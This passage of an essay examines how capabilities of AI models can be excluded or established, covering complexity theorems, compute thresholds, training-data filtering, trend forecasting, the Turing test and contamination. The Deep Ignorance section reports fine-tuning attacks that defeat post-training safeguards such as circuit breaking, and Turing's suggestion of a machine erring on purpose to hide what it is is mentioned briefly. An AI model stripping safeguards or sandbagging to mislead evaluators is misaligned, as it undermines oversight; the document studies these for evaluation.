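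They then use the time hierarchy theorem. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved this theorem in 1965, showing that a computer can solve more problems if it has sufficiently more time. So there are problems that no procedure limited to about N² · d operations can solve. The Sikkas conclude that if a prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is smaller than N, a language model or an agent "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response".

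The time hierarchy theorem is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The theorem establishes that some problems need more time, but not that any particular everyday task is one of them. A task that takes n³ steps also doesn't necessarily exceed the available computation. If the prompt has fewer than d tokens, n³ is always less than N² · d, and d is in the thousands for many current models. The Sikkas' example of matrix multiplication has the same problem. Two n-by-n matrices contain 2n² entries, so a prompt that includes them has at least 2n² tokens. N² is therefore at least 4n⁴, which is more than the n³ multiplications of the schoolbook method.

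Another of their examples is the question of how many strings of length k can be made from n tokens. They argue that the model can't answer because there are nᵏ strings to list. Listing them would take at least nᵏ steps, but the number of strings can be calculated without listing them, by raising n to the power k.

### Does the operation count limit the whole answer?

The most serious problem is that N² · d is the amount of computation needed to produce one token, while the Sikkas treat it as the limit for a whole response. In yonkeltron's forum thread *Hallucination Stations*, the commenter hwayne compares this to arguing that a processor can't sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work in each clock cycle. A response of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 passes, and each can use the results of earlier ones. This mechanism underlies Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem about transformers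 and P, which conflicts with the general claim that agents can't do tasks of cubic complexity.

The Sikkas give two reasons for doubting that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, escape the limit. The first is that each step still has the same complexity, which is true but repeats the mistake about single tokens. The second, which is a better argument, is that developers allow too few tokens for many complex tasks. The Sikkas support this with Apple's experiments on puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi. A calculation with n³ steps needs 125,000 steps when n is 50, which could fit in a context window of a million tokens, but a billion when n is 1,000, which could not. The limit then depends on the size of the task and how much text the developer allows.

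Tools weaken the argument further. An agent that can run code doesn't need to carry out a billion steps in text. It can write a short program and have a processor execute it. The model only has to write the program correctly, and the computation needed to run it has little to do with N² · d. The Sikkas apply their conclusion to agents without analysing this case. They also concede that several language models working together can "obviously achieve higher abilities". But a scaffold can call the same model many times and pass each result to the next call, so it is hard to see why several models should escape the limit if one model called repeatedly does not.

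### Is checking as hard as solving?

The Sikkas also argue that one agent cannot check another's work on a hard task, because checking would take at least as long as doing it. As hwayne points out, they confuse the time needed to find a solution with the time needed to verify one. For example, checking a completed sudoku is much quicker than solving the puzzle.

Matrix multiplication is again a counterexample. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check whether C is the product of A and B without multiplying them. The checker picks a random list of numbers, x, calculates A(Bx) and Cx, and compares the results. This takes about 3n² multiplications for n × n matrices. A wrong C may pass once by luck, but it is very unlikely to keep passing when the test is repeated with new random numbers.

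The Sikkas' example is the travelling salesperson problem, where the checker must confirm that a route through n cities is the shortest possible. This is harder than checking the route's length. They say that, without shortcuts, the checker must compare (n − 1)!/2 routes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20 cities. However, a method published in 1962 by Michael Held and Richard Karp, and independently by Richard Bellman, finds the exact answer without trying every route. It takes roughly n² · 2ⁿ steps, or about 420 million for 20 cities, so an agent that can run a program on a laptop can easily solve the problem at that size.

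### Hard cases, rough answers and human limits

Complexity theorists usually measure a problem by its worst case, so a problem counts as hard if some inputs are hard, even if most inputs that arise in practice are easy. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is a standard example of a hard problem, yet engineers routinely use SAT solvers on large formulas from chip design. To prove that an agent cannot schedule airline crews, someone would need to show that the schedules airlines need are among the hard cases. The Sikkas mention booking travel and filing taxes as work that companies want agents to do, but they give no evidence that these tasks require more computation than an agent can perform.

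Many tasks also don't require an exact answer. A delivery company would usually accept a route slightly longer than the shortest one, and fast methods can find such routes. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their negative results concern exact solutions and extend to approximate ones only where mathematicians have shown that approximation is hard too.

The Sikkas use an unusual standard for success. They say a model may "accidentally" give a correct answer to a task beyond its complexity, but they count this as a hallucination because the model did not carry out the task properly. Their theorem therefore doesn't exclude correct answers, so a company can't use it to predict whether an agent's work will be wrong.

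The time hierarchy theorem applies to every computer, and people have limits too. A person who checked one route per second would need nearly two billion years to try every route through 20 cities. Human planners can still plan such trips because they use better methods, accept a good route without insisting on the shortest, and run software. If an agent can do the same, the theorem gives no reason to think it will fail at work that people can do. The Sikkas point out that one can always write a prompt that demands more operations than the model will perform, but one could set a person or a supercomputer an impossible task in the same way.

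### Applying a theorem to a deployed system

A theorem applies only to systems that meet its assumptions, and people who use one to exclude a capability should check at least these five things:

- Does the system have the same architecture? The TC⁰ result assumes that text passes through a fixed number of layers once per token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more successive steps without writing anything down.
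- What precision does the theorem assume? Constant precision gives AC⁰ and logarithmic precision gives TC⁰, while some proofs that transformers can simulate any computer assume unlimited precision. Real systems often use 16 or 32 bits, so it also matters whether the inputs are long enough for the result to apply.
- How many steps may the model take before it answers? A proof about immediate answers doesn't carry over to a model that can write thousands of intermediate tokens.
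- Which tools can it use? If the scaffold can run programs, store notes or call the model again, the theorem has to cover the whole system.
- What counts as success? A theorem may exclude perfect answers on inputs of every length, while the user needs only good answers on most inputs of ordinary size.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala prove that models must sometimes invent facts if their probabilities meet a statistical condition called calibration. The result concerns arbitrary facts that a model can't work out from its training data, and it doesn't depend on the transformer architecture or the number of operations a model performs. The theorem doesn't cover a system that breaks the calibration condition, perhaps because its developer trained it to say "I don't know".

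Input length can matter a great deal even when everything else matches. If a model with 100 layers used two layers for each round of combining swaps, it could combine 2⁵⁰ swaps in 50 rounds, far more than any prompt could contain. Training may never produce such an efficient method, but the theorem doesn't exclude it at any length a user would try.

Under their assumptions, these theorems exclude some capabilities. A transformer with fixed depth and constant precision cannot determine, in one pass, whether arbitrarily long strings contain an odd number of ones. If the standard conjectures hold, a fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision cannot, without intermediate steps, track arbitrarily long sequences of rearrangements or solve every system of linear equations. No computer, however much reasoning it writes out, can solve an undecidable problem, such as determining for every program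 whether it will eventually stop.

These are all precisely defined problems with inputs of unlimited length. Someone who wants to exclude a dangerous capability is usually worried about a different kind of task, such as breaking into a particular computer network. That task has a limited size and many possible solutions, and the attacker needs only one to work. None of these theorems rules it out for a model that can write intermediate steps and run programs.

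## Exclusion from computing power, training data and past trends

People who make decisions about real models rarely have a theorem, so they argue from experience. They reason that if no model trained with so little computing power has managed a task, the next such model probably can't either. This argument excludes the ability before anyone tests the new model, but its evidence comes from tests of earlier models. It therefore depends on how closely the new model resembles the earlier ones, and it can fail if the new model was trained with a better method.

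### Computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Models trained with more compute have generally done better on benchmarks. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, which makes it convenient for legislators.

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators presume that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that the model, because of its specific characteristics, exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Unless the Commission accepts the argument, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks,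 report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

The Act's presumption applies only to models above 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and it does not treat models below that threshold as harmless. The Commission can designate a model on other grounds, such as benchmark results or number of users. But a developer below the threshold has no duty to notify anyone, so in practice a model can go unexamined because it was trained with less computing power.

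A fixed compute threshold works only if capable models keep needing that much compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had assumed the models used far more, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

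The figure matters most for California's SB 53, whose threshold is 10²⁶ FLOPs. A model below that can still be above the EU's threshold, so the disclosure doesn't show that any Claude model falls outside the European rules. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, and that the company has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. The disclosure also covers only "most" of this year's Claude models, so some may not have been below 10²⁶. In a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than that.

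Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given level of ability falls. They used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability, C, and related it to the number of training operations, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. If C stays the same, the compute needed therefore falls each year by a factor of

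exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

If the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, it falls by a factor of 216 (6 × 6 × 6) over three years. An ability that once took 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, would then take about 4.6 × 10²², less than half a percent as many. A developer who used just under 10²⁵ operations could build a model that would have needed about 2.2 × 10²⁷ three years earlier.

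The sixfold rate is very uncertain, because the three Llama families gave different values of k. The full range runs from no gain to a factor of 50 a year. Other estimates are lower. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the efficiency of image classifiers doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates for language models, from Epoch AI (a research group), Gundlach and colleagues, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The table extends each rate over three years.

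| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain over three years | Operations then needed for what once took 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 times | 4.8 times | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI, halving every eight months | 2.8 times | 23 times | 4.4 × 10²³ |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Amodei | 4 times | 64 times | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 216 times | 4.6 × 10²² |

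These calculations assume that a better algorithm helps small and large training runs equally. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs more. In his invented example, a new design makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Developers of small models would then gain less than the gains shown in the table, though probably still enough to make a fixed threshold out of date within a few years.

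As a compute threshold ages, it covers models far behind the frontier, which the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities was not meant to include. It also misses models that can do what only the regulated ones could do when the law was written. For dangerous abilities, missing these models is the worse error, because an ability to help make a weapon remains dangerous even when newer models are better at it.

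Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before developers train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks. It might predict capabilities better than compute does, because it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to use this loss for shared safety standards.

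Kaplan replied with OpenAI's own figures. Faisal reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90 but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates the least it is likely to be capable of, but not the most. Excluding an ability requires an upper limit on what the model can do, so a high loss is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

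### Training data

A gap in the training data is a narrower reason for exclusion because it concerns one subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) created such a gap on purpose in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed texts related to biological weapons from the data. To find these texts, they compiled a list of technical terms and flagged documents that contained at least two. Their stricter filter removed every flagged document, or about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a smaller model to put harmless documents back in the final phase. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute for training.

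The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The test is easy to game, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, against 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model is never shown the options side by side, and compared the probability it assigns to each one. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on that version. Their scores for general knowledge and common sense did not fall.

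O'Brien and his colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the biology they had missed. The models still substantially resisted learning it after up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous topics. It soon stopped working even when the researchers continued training on ordinary Wikipedia text, whereas filtering kept working.

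This resistance is better evidence of inability than the low test scores alone. A model that regains knowledge after a little unrelated training presumably had it all along, whereas one that learns slowly from the relevant texts probably lacked it.

However, the filtered models could still use information supplied to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. An agent with a search tool might therefore make up for its missing knowledge by finding the right paper. The researchers note that a person could use the same tool without the model, which limits how much the model adds. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, but every defence failed against an attack that combined further training with supplied text.

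The experiment also tested knowledge of facts, using small models that were not competitive with others of their size. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the general biology that remained, and the researchers leave the effect of scale to future work. They also do not consider 10,000 steps a great obstacle. Their attack took about 17 hours on two chips, although an attacker would also need good texts, and the WMDP tests and data cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering seems best suited to precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. The ability to break into computer networks would be much harder to filter out, because it draws on ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn.

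### Predicting abilities from smaller models

The third route is to measure smaller or older models and extend the trend. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues argued that this sometimes fails. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. On a test of short sums, for example, GPT-3's scores stayed near zero until the model had about 13 billion parameters, and then rose sharply.

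Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns a point only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
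|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The left column rises steadily, but on a test of 100 questions, the models in the first two rows would probably score zero, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly a few rows later. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's progress at arithmetic looked much smoother. When the team used more test questions, it also found that weaker models answered some correctly where earlier results had shown no success.

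The reply made such abilities look more predictable, but the jumps still matter. A program with one wrong symbol may not run, so its user cares about the right-hand column. The example also shows that a score of zero on an all-or-nothing test is weak evidence for excluding a capability, because the model may be very poor at every step or may be only one or two improvements away from success.

More recent work forecasts benchmark scores from general ability. Ho and colleagues assume an S-shaped relation between a model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

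score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

α sets how steeply the score rises. For example, if α is 5, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 0.7%, and a model that matches it scores 50%. Ho's team found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, so at that rate the top score would rise from under 1% to 50% in less than two years.

Forecasts of this kind are least reliable when every model scores near zero, which is also when someone would most like to use them to exclude an ability. Such scores lie on the flat part of the curve and barely show how far away the steep part is. The researchers think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, which would make the abilities being tested look further off than they are.

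A model's general ability also predicts its individual skills imperfectly. Claude models did better than the method predicted on a test of fixing software and worse on a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Someone relying on an average trend could therefore wrongly exclude a skill that one developer has worked on especially hard.

A model's score also depends on effort after training. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of forecasting how agents perform, checking them against known results. In their preferred method, they predict a general rating from a model's release date, then a benchmark score from that rating. Apollo Research's summary, which has the same title, gives two forecasts for each of three benchmarks in programming, cybersecurity and AI research. The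 lower forecast assumes a basic scaffold, and the higher one assumes that somebody has improved the scaffold, tools and instructions to get the best out of the model. The higher forecast is the relevant one for ruling out a dangerous ability, since a determined user will make that effort.

Trends can also change speed. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress nearly doubled in about April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, around the time developers began training models to reason at length. Someone who extended the earlier trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models. The forum writer nostalgebraist writes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this change came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's trend sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. If so, an industry-wide trend can mislead forecasters about individual companies.

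Single models can also depart from a trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model that by that count arrived about six months ahead of the trend. Anthropic credits the gains it can identify to human research but keeps the details private, so outsiders could hardly have included them in a forecast. A five-month margin would have been too small to exclude an ability from that model on the basis of the trend.

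## Behaviour as sufficient evidence

Nobody could have predicted the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview from the industry's trend, but evaluators could give it tasks and see what it did. People who think that behaviour settles questions about capability treat every argument from design, data or trends as a prediction, and they give the system's actual performance more weight. Alan Turing gave the classic version of this view, and four researchers revived it in the journal *Nature* in February 2026.

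### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and proposed a game to replace it. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. The machine does well if the interrogator guesses wrong as often as when the man played.

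Typing hides the players' looks and voices, and the interrogator may bring up almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. The player takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing expected a well-programmed machine to make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine. He also accepted that a machine might think in a way very unlike a person and so play badly. Failure therefore shows little about whether a machine can think, but he saw no need to worry about this if a machine played well.

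Turing also tried to explain why people were sure that a machine would never do certain things, such as learn from experience or do something really new. They seldom gave reasons, and he suspected that they had seen only machines that did one narrow job and concluded that all machines had to be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He attributed many of the limits people had noticed to the machines' small storage. Until shortly before he wrote, storage for even a thousand digits was very rare.

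This explains how someone could come to believe such a claim without good grounds. It doesn't show that the claim is false, and it doesn't apply to someone who has other grounds, such as a theorem. Turing answered the mathematical objection separately, pointing out that nobody had proved that human minds are free of the limits logicians had proved for machines.

Turing made a related point about Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything". He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the evidence available to her gave her no reason to think it could. But with enough storage and speed, the Engine could have imitated any other digital computer, so if any of them can originate something, the Engine could have too.

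Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view. He wrote that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and trying the experiment. He guessed that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that in a 2025 experiment judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual humans.

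### The same standard for people and machines

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. They start with how we judge other people, observing that "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). We go by what people say and which problems they can solve. This is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence. When a student solves unfamiliar problems in several subjects, the best explanation is usually that the student is intelligent. Chen and colleagues think the same standard should apply to machines.

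They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, because no person has either. They then sort the evidence into three levels, each more demanding than the last:

- conversation and basic literacy, as in Turing's game
- expert work, such as gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields
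- revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make

They say that the best models have reached the first two levels, and that this is already more than we ask of a person.

The harder levels matter because conversation alone is weak evidence. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, by the philosopher Ned Block (1981), describes a program of about 200 lines by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words such as "father" and replying with stock questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) borrows Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". A program like Weizenbaum's can pass only the first, and it could not win a medal at a mathematical olympiad with stock questions.

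The reasoning can be put in terms of probability. Let G be the hypothesis that a model has a general ability to solve problems of some kind, R the hypothesis that it only recombines pieces of its training text, and E a success on a new problem. Then:

P(G | E) / P(R | E) = P(G) / P(R) × P(E | G) / P(E | R)

The first ratio on the right is how plausible G was relative to R beforehand, and the second is how much better G predicted the success. Suppose someone initially thinks R is a hundred times as likely as G, and each success is four times as likely under G. Five successes multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, so G ends up about ten times as likely as R. This works only if the successes are independent, and five successes on problems from the same leaked exam provide little more evidence than one.

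R is roughly what critics mean when they call language models "stochastic parrots", and according to Johnson it implies that models must fail on truly new problems. When a model solves a problem that looks new, a critic may answer that it can't have been truly new. The critic may be right, and can show it by finding the solution in the training data. But if the only evidence that the problem was old is that the model solved it, the critic has weakened the hypothesis so that it rules out less. If this happens enough times, the hypothesis becomes axiomatic rejection, which no performance could refute.

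Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, denies that he is offering a hypothesis. He argues that nobody needs evidence to conclude that the stage magicians Penn and Teller only simulate magic, because sleight of hand is not the kind of method that could produce real magic. In his view, computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, so a better program is likewise just a more convincing illusion. Like Searle's Chinese Room argument, this does not imply that there is any particular task a computer cannot perform. Feser also objects that the definition in *Nature* is circular, since "cognitive" tasks are often just tasks that require intelligence. This is a fair objection to the word, but someone interested in capabilities can drop it and ask which tasks the system can do. *Turing cycles* (2026) comes close to this approach when it describes human-level intelligence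 as a "grab bag of abilities".

The philosopher Tim Maudlin accepts inference to the best explanation but objects, in the comments on Daily Nous, that it must use all the evidence, including how the system came about. A glance is normally enough to tell that fruit in a grocery grew on a plant, but not if you know that many people have been making imitation fruit. In terms of the formula, his point is that people and machines start with different prior odds, so the same behaviour can justify different conclusions. This seems right, and it weakens the claim that one standard should apply to both. Behaviour still matters, because enough independent successes can outweigh any prior odds short of certainty.

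### A machine that looks up every answer

Block argued that behaviour alone, however good, cannot establish intelligence. He imagined programmers listing every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible, and storing the list in a simple machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The machine always gives a sensible answer, yet Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

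He also gave rough figures for the size of the list. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then:

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

A smaller version stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say, so only the judge's 50 sentences multiply the possibilities. It still needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ particles, so a machine that stored one reply on each could cover five exchanges, which need 10⁷⁵ replies, but not six. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Stuart Shieber derived the limit from how much information space can hold and how fast signals can travel. According to his summary, *in support of behavioral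 tests of intelligence* (2015), such a machine could pass a test lasting at most a few seconds.

Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition. If "intelligent" meant "able to give sensible answers", the idea of an unintelligent machine that gave sensible answers would be contradictory, and it isn't. This argument works against the definition, but not against someone who treats behaviour as evidence about real machines. A fingerprint is good evidence that someone was in a room, even though a perfect forgery is logically possible.

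Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes that the table would lack intelligence. He points out that no human has to write the entries. If scientists had a working computer model of a mind, another program could convert it into a table of replies. McDermott regards that table as an optimised version of the model, with as good a claim to intelligence as the model.

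The dispute over whether the machine is intelligent matters less than it seems to for the question of what a system can do. Block says that the machine can answer sensibly whatever the judge types, and denies only that this capacity amounts to intelligence. A table with a working method of attack for every computer network would be as dangerous as a skilled attacker, even if it had no intelligence.

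Real models are far too small to be such tables. At 16 bits each, the 175 billion weights of the largest GPT-3 hold 2.8 × 10¹² bits. Even ten trillion weights would hold only 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, less than one for each of the 10¹⁵ sentences with which, on Block's figures, a judge might open the conversation. A model that copes with arbitrary openings must therefore work out many of its answers from something more compact than a table. Maudlin replies that language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being enormous. But this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is what he and Chen disagree about.

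### Answers the model has already seen

A model can do well on a test by storing the answers to that test, without storing every possible answer. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. Block gives the analogy of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves on to the other. Both grandmasters see brilliant play, but Jones needs no skill at chess because they are really playing each other.

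How much contamination inflates a score depends on how many questions leaked. If a model has memorised a share c of the questions and can answer a share p of the others, its score is:

s = c + (1 − c)p

A model that scores 80% on a test after memorising a tenth of the questions can answer about 78% of the rest, or 60% of the rest if it has memorised half. This calculation is correct only if the memorised questions are no easier than the others and the model recalls them perfectly. Contamination usually makes an ability look greater than it is, but accounts for the whole score only when the model can answer none of the remaining questions.

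Contamination threatens claims about capability because a model that has memorised last year's exam may still fail this year's. Block's table does not pose the same threat, because it would handle any question.

Evaluators can check for this without a theory of intelligence. They can write new questions after the developer has collected the training data, or change the names and numbers in old ones. They can also ask follow-up questions, as Turing suggested. He compared his game to an oral examination, which reveals whether a student really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks the writer of a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the writer answers that it wouldn't scan.

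A problem that nobody has solved is an even better check, because its solution can't have been in the training data, although the methods needed to solve it may have been. One reader commenting on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* describes some AI-assisted solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős as between applying known techniques and inventing new ones, but closer to the former. Much human research would also fit that description.

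### Does the training objective explain the behaviour?

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter replying to Chen and colleagues in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and models as two black boxes that we can judge only by their outputs. He argues that intelligence is the best available explanation of human behaviour because nobody fully understands how human minds produce it. Engineers built language models, however, and know that they work by "statistical optimization of token prediction". Vannacci thinks this already explains what models do, so there is no need to add intelligence. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer Italian version, he says that a system whose architecture and objective we know is complex but not mysterious.

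His argument works only if knowing the objective and the architecture is the same as knowing the mechanism. But developers choose only the objective and the architecture, and training produces the weights, which determine what the model computes. Turing anticipated this when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors in *Nature*, says of today's models that "we lack a detailed account of how their abilities emerged".

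The false-belief experiment with GPT-3 is a good test of Vannacci's claim. The largest version did far better than the smallest, although both shared a basic design and a training objective, predicting tokens. The objective can't explain the difference, so treating it as a complete explanation is the redescription fallacy again. Knowing the models' sizes helps a little, but nobody could have calculated either score from size without running the test.

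Researchers do learn about mechanisms by examining trained models. Another reader of Leiter Reports mentions Anthropic's work on "induction heads", which researchers found this way. These parts of a transformer find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it there. Such a discovery can be consistent with the claim that the model has an ability. If researchers found that a model does sums by adding digits and carrying, they would have explained its answers and confirmed that it can add.

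Vannacci says that artificial general intelligence is possible in principle, but that establishing it would require behaviour that the system's known mechanism cannot fully account for. This standard seems impossible to meet once engineers understand a machine completely, because the known mechanism will then account for everything it does. Applied to people, the standard would mean that a complete neuroscience left no grounds for calling anyone intelligent. Vannacci could reply that people would still count as intelligent because we formed the concept of intelligence from the human case. The difference between people and machines would then come from the history of the concept, and it would no longer matter whose mechanism we understand.

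### When a system passes one version and fails another

Anyone who treats behaviour as sufficient evidence of a capability has to count failures as well as successes. A commenter on Leiter Reports describes a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked models to draw a possum with a given number of body parts labelled. They drew the animal well and added the right number of labels, but the labels pointed more or less at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. Anyone who takes the drawing as evidence that the models know what a possum looks like should also take the labels as evidence against it.

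Another commenter blames developers for training the image-handling parts of these systems separately and joining them to the language model afterwards. That may be correct, but a defender of the models who accepts it without checking is retreating in the same way as a critic who declares every solved problem old. The explanation has to yield predictions of its own, such as that the same models should do much better when asked in words where a possum's ears are, and that a model whose developers trained the two parts together should make fewer such mistakes.

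If no explanation of this kind holds up, someone who holds this view has to narrow the claim to say that the system can do one version of the task but not the other. An average score can hide this difference. Suppose a test has 100 questions in each of two versions. A model that gets half of each version right and a model that gets all of one right and none of the other both score 50%, but only the second is reliable on one of the versions. *Turing cycles* similarly says that models have human-level intelligence in one sense and lack it in another.

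Chen and colleagues answer the complaint that language models invent facts by pointing out that people have false memories and biases too. This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfection, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of error are alike. One reader of Daily Nous notes that philosophy professors can usually say which topics they know less well, and doubts that anyone can predict a language model's mistakes in this way. We know from long experience which human abilities go together. A student who can explain a proof can usually apply it, so an examiner can infer a lot from a few questions. Evaluators have much less experience with models, so they need to test more versions of a question before drawing the same conclusion.

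Turing's own paper describes a small program he wrote for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not yet entered. Most systems are more regular than that, but the replies alone don't reveal how regular a system is. Predicting how a model will do on an untested version of a task therefore also requires an assumption about how it produces its answers.

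## Why behaviour has to be interpreted

Some researchers agree that nobody can establish what a model can do without testing it, but hold that a score proves nothing until someone has a theory of what the test measures. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) develop this view in detail in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They imagine someone called Kevin and ask how to find out whether he can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries.

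The obvious test is to show Kevin some vases and count his correct answers. The examiner has to choose the vases and decide what counts as correct, and then treats the score as a measure of Kevin's ability. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. If the examiner used Yuan vases, Kevin's score would be evidence of his ability with Ming vases only if the two kinds are similar enough.

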